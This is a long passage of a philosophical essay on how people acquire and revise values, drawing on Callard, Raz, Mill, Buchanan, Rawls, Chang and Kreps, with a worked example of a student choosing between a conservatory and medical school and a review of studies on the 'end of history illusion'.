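One of Callard's main examples concerns two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get one without understanding music at all. Jane would not, but she can't satisfactorily explain what she hopes to gain from the class, and she promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer. If she said she was listening for the sake of the music, she would be claiming a love she does not have yet, but if she said she was there for the grade, she would sound like Brad. Giving both reasons would not help, because she would be describing a music lover who had strangely enrolled in a music appreciation class.

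Callard concludes that Jane acts on a single reason with two sides. One side appeals to her as she is now, and the other is the value of music as she will later understand it. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, from a word for anticipation. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she adds that a person acting on such a reason knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

She also argues that proleptic reasons are not "internal" reasons, which a person could reach by reasoning correctly from her present desires. This separates aspiration from some kinds of extrapolation. An adviser could give Jane every fact about music and correct all her inferences, and the music might still not move her, because she needs to spend time listening. An adviser who had been through the conservatory would know more, but would then face the old problem of comparing lives from the inside.

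### Whether a new value can be a person's own work

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that challenges the idea that people can deliberately acquire values. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, it is not really new, but if it doesn't, it seems to have come from chance or from other people, so she did not bring about the change herself.

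Suppose Mira cares about comforting the sick and comes to value music because it comforts them. She has only worked out a consequence of what she already cared about. Now suppose she used to dislike music. Learning that it comforts patients doesn't explain why she gave up her dislike instead of her wish to comfort people. Either she already cared more about comforting people, and so was still following her old values, or she had no basis for the choice and changed on a whim. She could say that she chose her concern for the sick at some earlier time, but that choice needs explaining too. Tracing such choices back far enough leads to a small child who was in no position to choose her values.

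Callard thinks the trouble comes from giving the earlier self authority over the later one. The philosopher Joseph Raz, for instance, compares adopting a goal to making a promise. A father who unwisely promises his son fireworks may then have a duty to provide them. Callard asks why the father made the promise, which starts the regress again. She proposes instead that the later self sets the standard by which the earlier self's efforts succeed or fail. This still connects the two selves, which is necessary for the change to be Mira's own work, but her new value doesn't have to follow from her old ones.

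When someone pinches herself to stay awake at a concert, the pinching on its own is a sign that she does not appreciate the music. It makes sense as a response to music only because she hopes one day to listen without pinching herself. She is imitating a person she has not yet become, and she hopes that person would approve of her. Callard denies that the future is causing the past here, because the listener's present, imperfect sense of music causes her to attend. Her later understanding shows whether that sense was a good reason to go.

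Callard also reinterprets the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a boat that its sailors must rebuild at sea because they can never dock. Philosophers often use the image to show that people can revise their values only from within. Callard points out that the sailors need not replace each plank with one of the same shape, so they could turn a rowing boat into a trireme.

Katsafanas doubts that any of this calls for a new kind of reason. He once hated running and wanted to stop throughout every run, although he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he noticed pleasures he had overlooked, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and only the balance between them changed. Callard could reply that Katsafanas began by cultivating himself,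 since he already valued the outdoors and a clear mind.

Another of his objections, that people seldom understand their goals completely, is harder to answer. Someone may quarrel with a friend on purpose without noticing her own jealousy. Jane can likewise give ordinary reasons for taking a music class: music seems valuable to her, people she respects love it, and she would like to understand why.

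Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard emphasizes the aspirant's ignorance over what she already understands. Callard's music student, for example, seems to respect music without wanting to hear any. Wolfson prefers the account in Plato's *Symposium*, in which love lies between ignorance and wisdom, so a lover of wisdom knows enough about it to want more. If the student already knows music in this partial way, her desire for more of it is enough to explain why she listens.

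The critics are probably right, and their version also resolves the dilemma more simply. Suppose Mira loves a song, explores the composer's other music, and then finds a teacher. At every step she acts on her own wish to hear more, so the change is her doing. But she could not have deduced from the first song everything she comes to care about. The dilemma leaves out this ordinary process, in which people act on what they want and then respond to what they find. Callard's view about standards is still useful because it gives Mira a reason to treat her current rating of 5 for music as a beginner's.

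### Aspiring to something bad

If the later self sets the standard, a bad later self would seem to set it too. A young man may admire the members of a gang, copy them, force himself through tasks that frighten him, and end up certain that it was worthwhile. Callard argues in *Self-Creation and Responsibility* that he was not aspiring, because aspiration is a kind of learning, and nobody can learn to see value where there is none. She contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which people make large changes in the world without learning why they are making them.

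This restricts what counts as aspiration, but it gives the young man little help beforehand. Like Jane, he dimly senses something good and relies on his elders. Most bad lives also have some value. Gangs offer loyalty and daring, and he may learn to appreciate both. In her essay on education, Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better.

Callard's answer also weakens the later self's authority. If the gangster's approval cannot make his apprenticeship a success, then the musician's approval cannot make hers a success either. Success in both cases depends on whether what they learned to love is worth loving. Callard considers the similar suggestion that the value of music, rather than her future self, guides the aspirant. She replies that pinching oneself counts as a response to music only in relation to the fuller response it leads to. That may explain how we interpret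 the pinching, but it doesn't show that the future listener's opinion makes music worth the effort. To exclude the gangster, Callard seems to need values that do not depend on anyone's later approval, and idealizing subjectivists deny that such values exist.

Aspiration handles the wall-staring pill better than a weighted sum does. Mira sees nothing good in staring at a wall, and the pill would change her without her learning anything, so taking it would not be aspiration, however high her later ratings were. The case would be less clear if she spent ten years learning to love the wall. According to Zen legend, the monk Bodhidharma sat facing a wall for nine years, and his admirers don't consider that time wasted. To decide whether to follow him, Mira would need to know whether he had found something there or had merely got used to it, and she could not settle that from his contentment or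 her own.

She can still use her present values as a check. Someone who cares about the people a gang robs has a good reason not to join, whatever the members say about loyalty. This check does not require her to approve, by her present values, of everything she becomes.

### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that ordinary decision theory breaks down for the choices that change a person most. In *Opting*, she describes three ways people make such changes. A person opts when she knows that she has a real choice, that it will transform her core beliefs and desires, and that she can't go back. One example is someone talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a nuclear physicist. She remains aware of the career she rejected and may measure her life against it. A convert, such as St Paul, feels that he has no alternative and looks back on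 his old life as wrong. A drifter makes one small decision after another and sees only in retrospect that together they determined the course of his life.

Someone who opts faces much the same problem that Paul later described, and Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual idea of rational choice is inadequate here. She doesn't call such people irrational, because they would be irrational only if they had failed to use an available rational method. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. She asks who is in a position to judge whether he decided well, and on whose behalf.

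Callard replies that becoming a parent or settling in a new country takes time, and that the process can be rational even if no single calculation at the start would justify it. An aspirant takes many small steps, as a drifter does, but she knows roughly where she is heading. Callard says that someone who moves from Classics to romance to music seems to be drifting. Her answer works well for Bill, who can begin with one class, but it is less help to Mira, who must choose between two places by a deadline. A glimpse of what musicians care about may easily justify an evening class, but Mira needs a much stronger reason to give up medical school.

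Ullmann-Margalit advises dividing a big step into smaller, reversible ones. A couple might live together before they marry, and an academic with an offer from an unfamiliar country might first teach there for a term. This resembles aspiration, but the attitude is different. Callard says she was not trying out Classics as one tries a new flavour of ice cream, because she had set herself the task of coming to like it. A student who dislikes her first month of Greek may have learned only that it is hard, whereas someone who dislikes a first spoonful of ice cream has learned what she wanted to know.

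The difference makes aspiration riskier. An aspirant can blame any disappointment on her own lack of understanding, and then nothing will ever persuade her to stop. Small steps can prevent this only if they remain reversible in practice. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that gradually increasing commitment can lock a person into a career or a marriage without the person ever making a definite decision.

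### Learning what matters from experience

On the simplest account of how experience teaches people what they value, they discover values they already had. Callard discusses a case that the philosopher Jean Hampton took from the newspapers. A man wanted as a teenager to be a clown, but his parents discouraged him. He studied at MIT, worked in Silicon Valley, took a business degree and made a lot of money on Wall Street. Then he realised that he might die without having gone to clown school, so he resigned and went. Callard points out how little he had to learn about what he wanted. His utility function might have been the same throughout, and so might that of Stigler and Becker's music listener, whose growing skill only makes music easier to appreciate. Other philosophers think that experience can also change or create the ends that people pursue.

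In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey argued that people revise their ends as they find out what it takes to reach them. He used Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down more houses whenever they want pork. Sensible people would reconsider whether they want pork, as well as how they get it. A fixed utility function could account for this example by assigning a low number to having pork but no house. Dewey's larger claim was that people form their ends while dealing with particular difficulties, rather than by consulting a complete ranking they already have, so there may be no number for experience to reveal.

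In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram compares learning what matters with learning from observation. Someone who has seen many swans can draw a general conclusion about swans, and someone who finds one prestigious job after another dreary can conclude that prestige is not worth pursuing, even if she had wanted it for its own sake. Millgram treats pleasure and displeasure as evidence for such conclusions. He argues that people need to reason this way because they meet new circumstances for which neither nature nor upbringing has prepared their desires. If Mira had a fixed utility function, her enjoyment of playing in an orchestra would be evidence only about desires she already had. For Millgram, it can also be evidence that playing is worth wanting, even if nothing in her earlier desires implied it. But the conservatory would train the feelings she relied on, so her later enjoyment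 would be less independent evidence than a sighting of a swan.

Learning a fixed function also supplies a target, so we can at least say what getting closer would mean. Kitcher, in *Progressive Valuation*, a draft book chapter, rejects any such target. He takes a person's values to be the order of priority among her desires, which is incomplete and varies with circumstances. People in the Weimar Republic, for example, exchanged family heirlooms for food, which they would not have done in better times. Kitcher adopts Dewey's distinction between prizing something and appraising it. People make progress when they overcome defects in their earlier judgments and the changes remain justified as further justified changes follow. They also revise their methods of appraisal as they see where past judgments went wrong. This account explains how there can be progress without an endpoint, but it gives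 a single person only limited guidance. If methods and values change together, a community might correct both or corrupt both, and it could take generations to find out which, while Mira has to reply to the conservatory this year.

Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, looks at an earlier stage of decision-making, when a person divides the future into options. She uses reinforcement learning, a theory in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take in which situations. Before it can learn, the agent needs a state space, which is a way of sorting the world into situations and actions. In the simplest version of the theory, a person's values are just her rewards. Aronowitz argues that human values are also partly in the state space. Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist, no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart. But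 when she plans lunch, she still asks herself which of the two to have. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and still holds some of her old values in the way she frames the question.

Aronowitz claims that current rewards do not fully determine how people divide what they see into events. In an experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which fits the tendency in French to use a new verb at that point. This result supports her claim, but it does not by itself show that the divisions are values.

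Aronowitz's case for aspiring to values one only partly grasps rests largely on examples like Hamza and Zaid. Hamza cares about birds, but when he buys windows he compares only single and double panes. He knows that a visible coating protects birds best, but he never thinks to compare windows by coating. If he regularly overlooks such things, Aronowitz would say that he only partly cares about birds. Zaid has no interest in birds at first, but his brother is an expert, and after many hours in his company Zaid has picked up his ways of talking and planning. Zaid now notices distinctions that matter to birds. Aronowitz argues that this gives him a reason to start caring about them, because it is better, other things being equal, for a person's values to fit together. If values were only rewards, his new way of seeing things would simply be a mistake.

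This differs from learning a fixed function because the list of outcomes changes as well as their ratings. Mira's table has a single column for life as a musician, which she rated 5. After a year of playing, she might divide it into quartets, orchestras and teaching, and rate them 8, 4 and 3. Her old rating would be the average of these if she had thought each equally likely. But she can now aim for quartets, which she prefers to medicine, rated 6. A defender of fixed values could say that Mira has only gained better information. On Aronowitz's view, though, she might never have looked for that information if she had not spent a year among people who care about the differences between these kinds of musical life.

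Aronowitz is not sure readers will agree with her about Zaid. His reason to care is fairly weak, because he could make his values coherent just as well by dropping the habits he learned from his brother. If his brother had taught him to sort strangers by race, dropping those habits would clearly be better. Experience can teach people to notice what matters, but it can also train them to overlook it, so they still need to ask where their categories came from.

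### When the conservatory would be aspiration

Whether Mira is gambling or aspiring depends on why she goes to the conservatory and what she does there. If she goes because she trusts the table and the musician's 9 is higher than the doctor's 8, she is betting that the training will work on her. She would then have good reason to take a pill that raised her rating of music to 9 overnight, since it would save her years of practicing scales. If she were aspiring, she would turn the pill down, because she wants to hear what musicians hear. Without that, the 9 would be worth as little to her as a grade without understanding would be to Jane.

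She needs to have heard some of it already. Perhaps she once played the viola part in a quartet, noticed for a minute or two how the four lines answered one another, and has wanted to follow the rest ever since. That would be a reason to think she rated music a 5 while missing most of what it offers. Her 6 for medicine could be more settled if it comes from a concern for sick people that she understands well. The one-point gap between the careers would then count for little, but she still wouldn't know how far to raise the 5. If she has glimpsed as much in medicine as in music, she could aspire to either, and Callard's account doesn't establish which she should choose.

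Once there, Mira would practise even when it bored her and ask her teachers whether she was getting it right. Callard compares this reliance on others to learning to ride a bicycle, where the child gradually replaces the helper's support with her own balance. Mira should also decide in advance what would make her stop, because otherwise she could take every dull month as a reason to try harder. She might resolve to leave after a year, while a medical school would still consider her, if she could hear nothing in a quartet that she would have missed before.

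Even then, she would be aspiring to only part of the change in her table. She may long to love music, but the conservatory would also make her lose interest in medicine, which she doesn't want. Callard discusses a similar case, in which a job will foreseeably make someone jaded and cynical. That person should take the job only if she thinks the good she can do outweighs this harm to her. Mira should weigh the fall in her interest in medicine, from 6 to 2, in the same way. She might also try to limit it, perhaps by volunteering on a hospital ward at weekends.

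Mira at least has musicians to learn from. Katsafanas observes that Callard's aspirants all have models to follow, and that she does not seem to discuss anyone who aspires to value something nobody else values. Callard comes closest with undergraduates who arrive at university not knowing which subject they will come to love, as she did when she started in physics and moved to Classics. But these students can learn to love a subject from people at the university who already do, while someone aspiring to a value that nobody yet holds would have no one to teach them.

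## The case for leaving values open

A person trying to acquire a value needs someone to learn it from, which may be impossible if the value is new. In 1500 no one could have aspired to sing opera well, because no one had yet composed an opera. Some philosophers and economists conclude that people should never treat a list of their values as complete. They argue that the freedom to form and revise one's values matters in itself, and that there may be no right answer about what to value that anyone could find in advance.

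### Values that did not exist before

Raz (2001) argues in *The Practice of Value* that some values exist only if people have at some time kept up a social practice that sustains them. Singers, teachers, audiences and critics, for example, sustain the kinds of excellence that belong to opera. They need not understand this excellence well, as long as they behave roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and act this way because they think doing so is worthwhile. Excellence in Greek tragedy did not exist before the Greeks began staging tragedies, but it has outlived the practice, and readers can still recognise it. Raz thinks nearly all values depend on practices in this way, either directly or through other values.

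If he is right, a utility function written down in 1500 would have been incomplete no matter how much its author knew. An adviser with perfect foresight might have predicted that people would invent opera and love it, but its value would not yet have existed for her to include.

A defender of fixed values can reply that people had always valued beauty and that opera was a new way of producing it. Raz could accept much of this, since he thinks people put general values into practice through more specific ones. But no one in 1500 could have worked out from a general love of beauty what makes a good opera, just as a child's horror of violence doesn't determine whether she will become a pacifist.

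Raz denies that his view makes values relative to a society. He thinks that once a value exists, it applies everywhere, even where nobody appreciates it. He also denies that people must approve of every practice around them. The practices that create friendship also create betrayal, and a practice may sustain something worthless that its members take to be good. A gang's admiration for cruelty therefore doesn't make cruelty valuable. Raz offers no special procedure for telling good practices from bad ones. People have to use all the concepts, information and arguments they have, and they may still get it wrong.

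### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended the freedom to start practices that others might later join. He argued that because people are fallible, they need "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions, as long as the experiments do not injure others. He admitted that few experiments would improve on established practice, but he thought that life would stagnate without those few. He also thought that most people would undervalue them, because a practice whose benefits unoriginal people could already see would not be original.

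Someone has to judge the result of an experiment, and each of Mira's two experiments would shape her into a judge who is satisfied with it. Other people can help a little by noticing how many musicians leave the profession, or whether doctors advise their children to follow them into medicine, but their own lives have shaped them too. Mill's historical evidence is also weak. He credited Europe's progress to its many different paths and claimed that China had stood still for thousands of years because its people had become alike, which is a caricature of Chinese history.

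Mill also argued that people benefit from choosing for themselves, however the experiments turn out. He thought that people who follow a good custom that suits them still lose something if they follow it only because it is the custom. In his view, people exercise judgment, discrimination and moral preference only when they choose, and these faculties weaken without use, as muscles do. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even ordinary, stunted people for them. He wrote that if a person has reasonable sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself.

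This gives Mira a reason not to let her parents decide for her, even if they would choose the career she would enjoy more, but it doesn't give her a reason to prefer either career.

### Wanting liberty before knowing what for

The economist James Buchanan thought that people want liberty because they do not know what they will come to want. In "Natural and Artifactual Man", an essay from the late 1970s, he rejected the usual economic argument that liberty is useful because it lets people satisfy their preferences. He wrote that a person "wants liberty to become the man he wants to become" (quoted in Rizzo 2013, *James M. Buchanan*).

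Stigler and Becker treated a trained ear as capital that helps the same person enjoy more music. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011), Buchanan objects to comparing learning with capital. He argues that an ordinary investor expects a larger income later, while someone who spends time and money on knowledge is investing in becoming a different person with a different utility function. He went further and denied that people have well-defined objectives until they choose.

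Rizzo supports this with the example of medical decisions. People writing instructions for their care in a future illness often have no settled preference and work out what they want as they decide. Their consent still matters. If its only purpose were to reveal what patients already wanted, a doctor who could predict their answers would not need to ask.

Experiments on gambling also suggest that people construct some preferences on the spot. One bet offers an 8 per cent chance of $100, and another an 80 per cent chance of $10, so each is worth $8 on average. Rizzo reports that people put a higher price on the first but choose the second when they have to pick one. Some economists respond by trying to work out what a person would prefer without such inconsistencies. In *Back to Buchanan?*, Dold (2018) draws on Buchanan to criticise this approach for assuming that people have "true preferences"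 for economists to recover.

The experiments count against the idea that people already have a complete ranking of their options, but they don't give Buchanan enough support, because someone whose preference depends on the wording of a question is hardly creating herself. Rizzo answers that the framing of a choice can influence us only if we accept it, but people can't reject an influence they haven't noticed.

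Buchanan also wanted people to be responsible for what they become. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he claims that explaining choices by genes or social environment removes freedom and responsibility. This is awkward for Mira, because her table assumes that her environment will largely determine her tastes. She can choose her training, but she may have much less control over how it changes her. Lewis and Dold (2019), in *James Buchanan on the Nature of Choice*, argue that he should have said more about which social structures help or prevent creative choices. For example, Mira can choose between two places, but a student whose family needs her wages may not have that choice.

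The political philosopher John Rawls asked what such structures should protect. Rawls, in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, imagines representatives who have to agree on principles for a society without knowing the religion, morality or way of life of the people they represent. He thinks they would insist on liberty of conscience, and he describes three grounds for it:

- Some people have convictions that they will not bargain over. A representative who accepted less liberty for minorities, hoping that her own people were in the majority, would not be taking their convictions seriously.
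- People need the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, because nothing guarantees that their present way of life is the most rational one for them.
- Using that capacity can itself be part of a good life. Someone may want to understand why her aims are worth having, and to make them her own, even if she ends up affirming the tradition she grew up in.

People with firm convictions and people who expect to change theirs can therefore support the same liberty. This makes Rawls's case easier to accept than Buchanan's, since it does not require anyone to believe that preferences do not exist until people choose. Rawls is also less critical than Mill of people who never revise their values. Mill wrote that a man who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's power of imitation, whereas Rawls would not criticise people for taking their aims on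 faith or from custom.

### Reasons that a person creates

Mira's right to choose doesn't determine what she should choose. In the talk *How to Make Hard Choices*, Chang (2014) gives a very similar example, a choice between becoming an artist and becoming an accountant. Chang thinks that in such cases neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. If music and medicine were equally good for Mira, a £500 bursary from the medical school should settle the matter. If she would still be torn, they weren't equal. Chang describes such options as "on a par". A utility function can't represent parity, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

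Chang thinks people can create new reasons when their existing ones don't settle what to do. *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang, 2013) begins with Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You have no reason to buy every stranger a ticket. If Harry is the barista who tells you about his pet iguana each morning, you may have a reason to tip him well. But committing yourself to him may give you a reason to buy him the ticket, or even to give him a kidney.

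You make a commitment in this sense by willing that Harry's needs be reasons for you to act, and under the right conditions your willing makes them reasons. It differs from a promise because nobody else needs to know about it. You can commit yourself or not, and either choice may have been perfectly rational. In an earlier paper, *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang uses the same idea to explain why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street, while others have most reason to teach or to go scuba diving.

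If Mira commits herself to music, she gains a new reason to practise. Carlsmith left open how creating a value differs from tossing a coin, and this offers one answer. A coin could select the conservatory, but it would not give her a reason to care about what she did there. On Chang's view, she still could not justify a lifetime of staring at a wall simply by willing it, because only some reasons come from the will, and the others weigh heavily against such a life.

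It is still hard to see how willing something could make it a reason, and Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such a power seems mysterious. A sceptic might say that a commitment to Harry is just a belief that he is special. Chang replies that other people could see the same evidence and believe the same thing without being committed to him. The sceptic could then say that the new reasons come from the feelings, habits and plans that build up around a commitment. Even if that is right, Mira would have reasons after choosing that no survey of her earlier values could have listed.

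If some reasons depend on commitments, two people could know the same facts, make no mistakes and still have most reason to live differently. Leibo and colleagues (2025), who write about designing AI systems for people with different moral views, reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people who kept talking under ideal conditions would eventually settle on a single ethics. They consider this assumption optional and doubtful, and would instead treat lasting disagreement as normal, let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, and divide authority among many centres.

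Present disagreement makes the axiom a risky basis for a plan. It doesn't refute the axiom, because nobody has yet talked under ideal conditions. Yudkowsky also hoped for convergence, but he wanted his process to fail safely if it didn't happen. Leaving values open reduces the need for such a safeguard, because people can cooperate on many things without expecting ever to agree on ethics.

### What an open choice is worth

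A utility function can represent a wish to stay open, as the economist David Kreps showed in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considers a person who first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. If she has a single ranking that never changes, a menu is worth as much as its best item. With her present ratings, Mira would value a choice between music and medicine at 6, the same as medicine alone. Kreps allows a menu to be worth more than any single item on it, because the person may not know what she will want when she picks.

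Her preferences over menus have to meet two main conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it. And if adding an item to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to a larger menu must bring none either. If a job in her uncle's insurance office adds nothing to a place at the conservatory, it also adds nothing to having both places. Kreps proved that someone who meets these conditions values menus as if she had a list of possible later tastes and, for each of them, looked at the best item on the menu:

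V(A) = Σₛ P(s) × (highest U(x, s) for any x in A)

Here A is the menu, s is one possible later taste, P(s) is its probability, and U(x, s) is how she would rate item x if she had that taste.

Suppose Mira takes a trial year, after which she will have either the musician's ratings or the doctor's, at even odds. Her possible menus are then worth:

| Menu after the trial year | With the musician's tastes | With the doctor's tastes | Average |
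|---|---|---|---|
| Music only | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Medicine only | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Music or medicine | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

Keeping both places is worth 2.5 points more to her than keeping only the conservatory. The function V never changes, so even a person with a fixed utility function can be willing to give something up for the chance to change her mind.

She need not be able to describe the tastes on the list. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) note in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that Kreps later reinterpreted his analysis as a model of unforeseen contingencies. A person may behave as if she had such a list when she only has a feeling that something might come up. In Kreps's original model, many lists fit the same behaviour. For instance, halving the probability of one taste and doubling all its ratings leaves V unchanged, apart from an adjustment to make the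 probabilities add up to 1. Dekel and colleagues give the person a richer set of menus to choose between, which makes the list essentially unique.

A person can still overlook a taste she may later have. Ahn and Sarver compare people's liking for flexibility with their later choices to identify when someone has completely overlooked a taste that she turns out to have. Suppose Mira also has a place to study history, which neither the musician nor the doctor would accept, so she would give it up for nothing. If there is really a one in five chance that the year will leave her rating history 9 and both other careers 4, giving up the place loses her 0.2 × (9 − 4) = 1 point on average. Values that nobody yet holds are the easiest to overlook, so this is probably the best practical reason to keep more options than one can justify individually.

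The 8.5 also depends on the assumption that Mira's later tastes should decide. By her present ratings, the trial year will lead to a life worth 5 or 6, with an average of 5.5, so she would do better to commit now to medicine, which she rates 6. Kreps's conditions rule out this preference for a smaller menu, but Dekel and colleagues allow for it. If she uses Pettigrew's method and gives her present self a weight of w, keeping both places is worth 8.5 − 3w and keeping only medicine is worth 5 + w. She should therefore keep both unless w is more than seven eighths. She doesn't have to settle the weight precisely, which makes openness attractive to someone who is unsure which self's ratings count.

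### When the choice shapes the tastes

That result assumes, as Kreps does, that a person's later tastes arrive with the same probabilities whatever menu she chooses. In Mira's original case, her tastes come from the training she chooses. If she goes straight to the conservatory, she will end up with the musician's tastes and rate her life 9. The earlier value of 6 for music included an even chance that she would be stuck there with the doctor's tastes, which can no longer happen. Likewise, going straight to medical school is worth 8 instead of 5.

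| | Later ratings only | Present self has weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the conservatory | 9 | 9 − 4w |
| Straight to medical school | 8 | 8 − 2w |
| Trial year, then either | 8.5 | 8.5 − 3w |

The trial year now falls exactly halfway between the other two, whatever weight she uses. It amounts to tossing a coin to decide which training will shape her, so it can never beat the better of them. In Kreps's model, openness insures her against ending up in a life that doesn't suit her, but she doesn't need that insurance if any life she enters will shape her to suit it.

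Real training is less reliable than that. If the conservatory again has a 25 per cent chance of leaving Mira's ratings unchanged, going there is worth 8 by her later ratings. Being able to switch to medicine afterwards would raise that to 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 6 = 8.25. Keeping her place in medicine would therefore gain her 0.25 points, a tenth of what it was worth when chance determined her tastes.

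If only later satisfaction counts, the calculation could also favor a menu containing nothing but a wall to stare at and a pill to make her enjoy it. Mill and Buchanan would both object that somebody else had changed her to enjoy this life instead of leaving her to find or make one that suited her. V does not measure that difference. Kreps's model can explain why an uncertain person would want options, but it does not capture the claim that forming one's own values matters in itself.

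### Openness as a value with a price

Mira could add that claim to her utility function. If she gave the trial year an extra point for letting her form her own tastes, it would score 9.5 by her later ratings, above the conservatory's 9. But openness would then be one more fixed value. Rizzo concedes something similar when he writes that autonomy can be a standard only insofar as we value it.

The objection that openness is itself a fixed value is correct, but it weakens the case only a little. A person who holds openness fixed has decided how she wants to come by her other values, but not what they will be. It is less clear whether she may also revise her commitment to openness. If she may, a free people could freely come to prefer obedience. *Stability of the Liberal Order, Moral Learning, and Constitutional Choice* (2021) identifies an unresolved tension in Buchanan's work between people's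 moral learning and the stability of liberal institutions. In *On Liberty*, Mill made an exception to his defence of freedom by denying that people should be free to sell themselves into slavery. A defender of openness probably needs at least one such exception, and the same problem arises when a civilisation decides what to leave to its descendants.

Keeping options open also has ordinary drawbacks. A trial year takes time, and the conservatory may not hold Mira's place. If she splits her effort between both subjects to avoid closing off either, she may not become good enough at either to work in an orchestra or a hospital. She might also prevent new values from forming. It can take years of playing to hear what experienced musicians hear, and someone who is always ready to leave may never get that far. So acquiring new values sometimes requires giving up other options.

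Some commitments are worth having only if they are closed to review. Chang notes that committing to Harry can mean deciding to stop deliberating about whether he is the right person. Someone who compared her friends with the alternatives every month, and kept only those who still scored highest, would be a poor friend. Kreps's formula cannot represent such commitments, because it gives an item the same rating whatever else is on the menu. For Mira, playing in a quartet whose members have all given up other careers might differ from playing in one while she keeps a medical place in reserve.

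Friends and musicians can settle a question for themselves while the law leaves it open. Mira can refuse to reconsider her marriage and still want divorce to be legal, much as Rawls's representatives protect the devout and the convert with the same liberty. Parfit's young nobleman went further and tried to bind an older self who would sincerely disagree with him. Someone who values the freedom to revise has a reason to side with the older self. But Mill's argument covers only choices that mainly concern the person making them, and whether the peasants get their land also concerns the peasants.

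## How far human values depend on the path

In Mira's table, the conservatory and medical school would leave her with opposite tastes. Suppose instead that the musician and the doctor she could become would come to agree if each lived and thought for long enough. An ideal adviser could then give Mira a single answer, and her possible later selves would have no lasting conflict. Most of the dispute between the five positions therefore depends on how path-dependent people's values are.

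The ideal experiment would put the same person through two different lives and compare the resulting values. Since nobody can run it, researchers ask people how much their values have changed, follow people for years, or compare groups whose experiences differed by chance. Only the group comparison tests path dependence directly, because people's values can change a great deal but in the same way whatever their experiences.

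### How much people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security. They then randomly assigned each person to answer again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. They compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered, with a standardised regression coefficient of −0.46. The gap was smaller among older people, but the coefficient was still −0.34 for those over fifty.

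To check whether the older people had misremembered how much their personalities changed, Quoidbach and colleagues compared their answers with a separate survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about nine years apart. They used a correlation on which 1 would mean no change. It was 0.52 for actual change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, which suggests that people remembered change fairly accurately but predicted too little of it. But the two surveys used different questionnaires, and Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the study of values included no such check.

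Berreby, a science writer, reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose Mira thinks her regard for tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by two points. Her best single guess is that it will stay the same, even though she is certain it will change. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this objection by asking 1,163 people how much they would "change as a person", and these people also expected less change than others remembered. But that question was about change in general, so the objection still applies to the result for values.

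In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) improved on the design by following the same people. They surveyed 155 American students a year apart and 203 graduating students four months apart, measuring personality, values and, in the second group, performance on a quiz. Across all the measures, people predicted much less change than later occurred (d = −0.72, where d is the gap in standard deviations). They also remembered less change than had occurred (d = −0.51), so the gap between prediction and memory was small (d = −0.18). Most of the prediction error came from people who got worse by the study's measures without expecting to.

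Even these figures probably exaggerate the mistake. People rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice, and the difference counts as change even if they haven't changed. When Molouki and colleagues gave their short personality test to another group twice in two weeks, the scores correlated at only about 0.8.

Whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change can depend on how the error is measured. *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used ratings from 2,390 Americans and concluded that most people did not expect too little change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) replied that a stable average can hide a lot of individual change. *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) answered that the original study had counted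 individuals as well as comparing averages. Ignoring the direction of change, 36 per cent had expected too little, 38 per cent had been accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. Yet the average predicted change was 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the average actual change was 0.97. Both sides can be right, because a minority who badly underestimate change can pull the average actual change above the average prediction.

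The evidence gives Mira a reason to distrust any feeling that her present values are final, but it doesn't show whether they would develop differently if she took the other place.

### Values over twelve years and more

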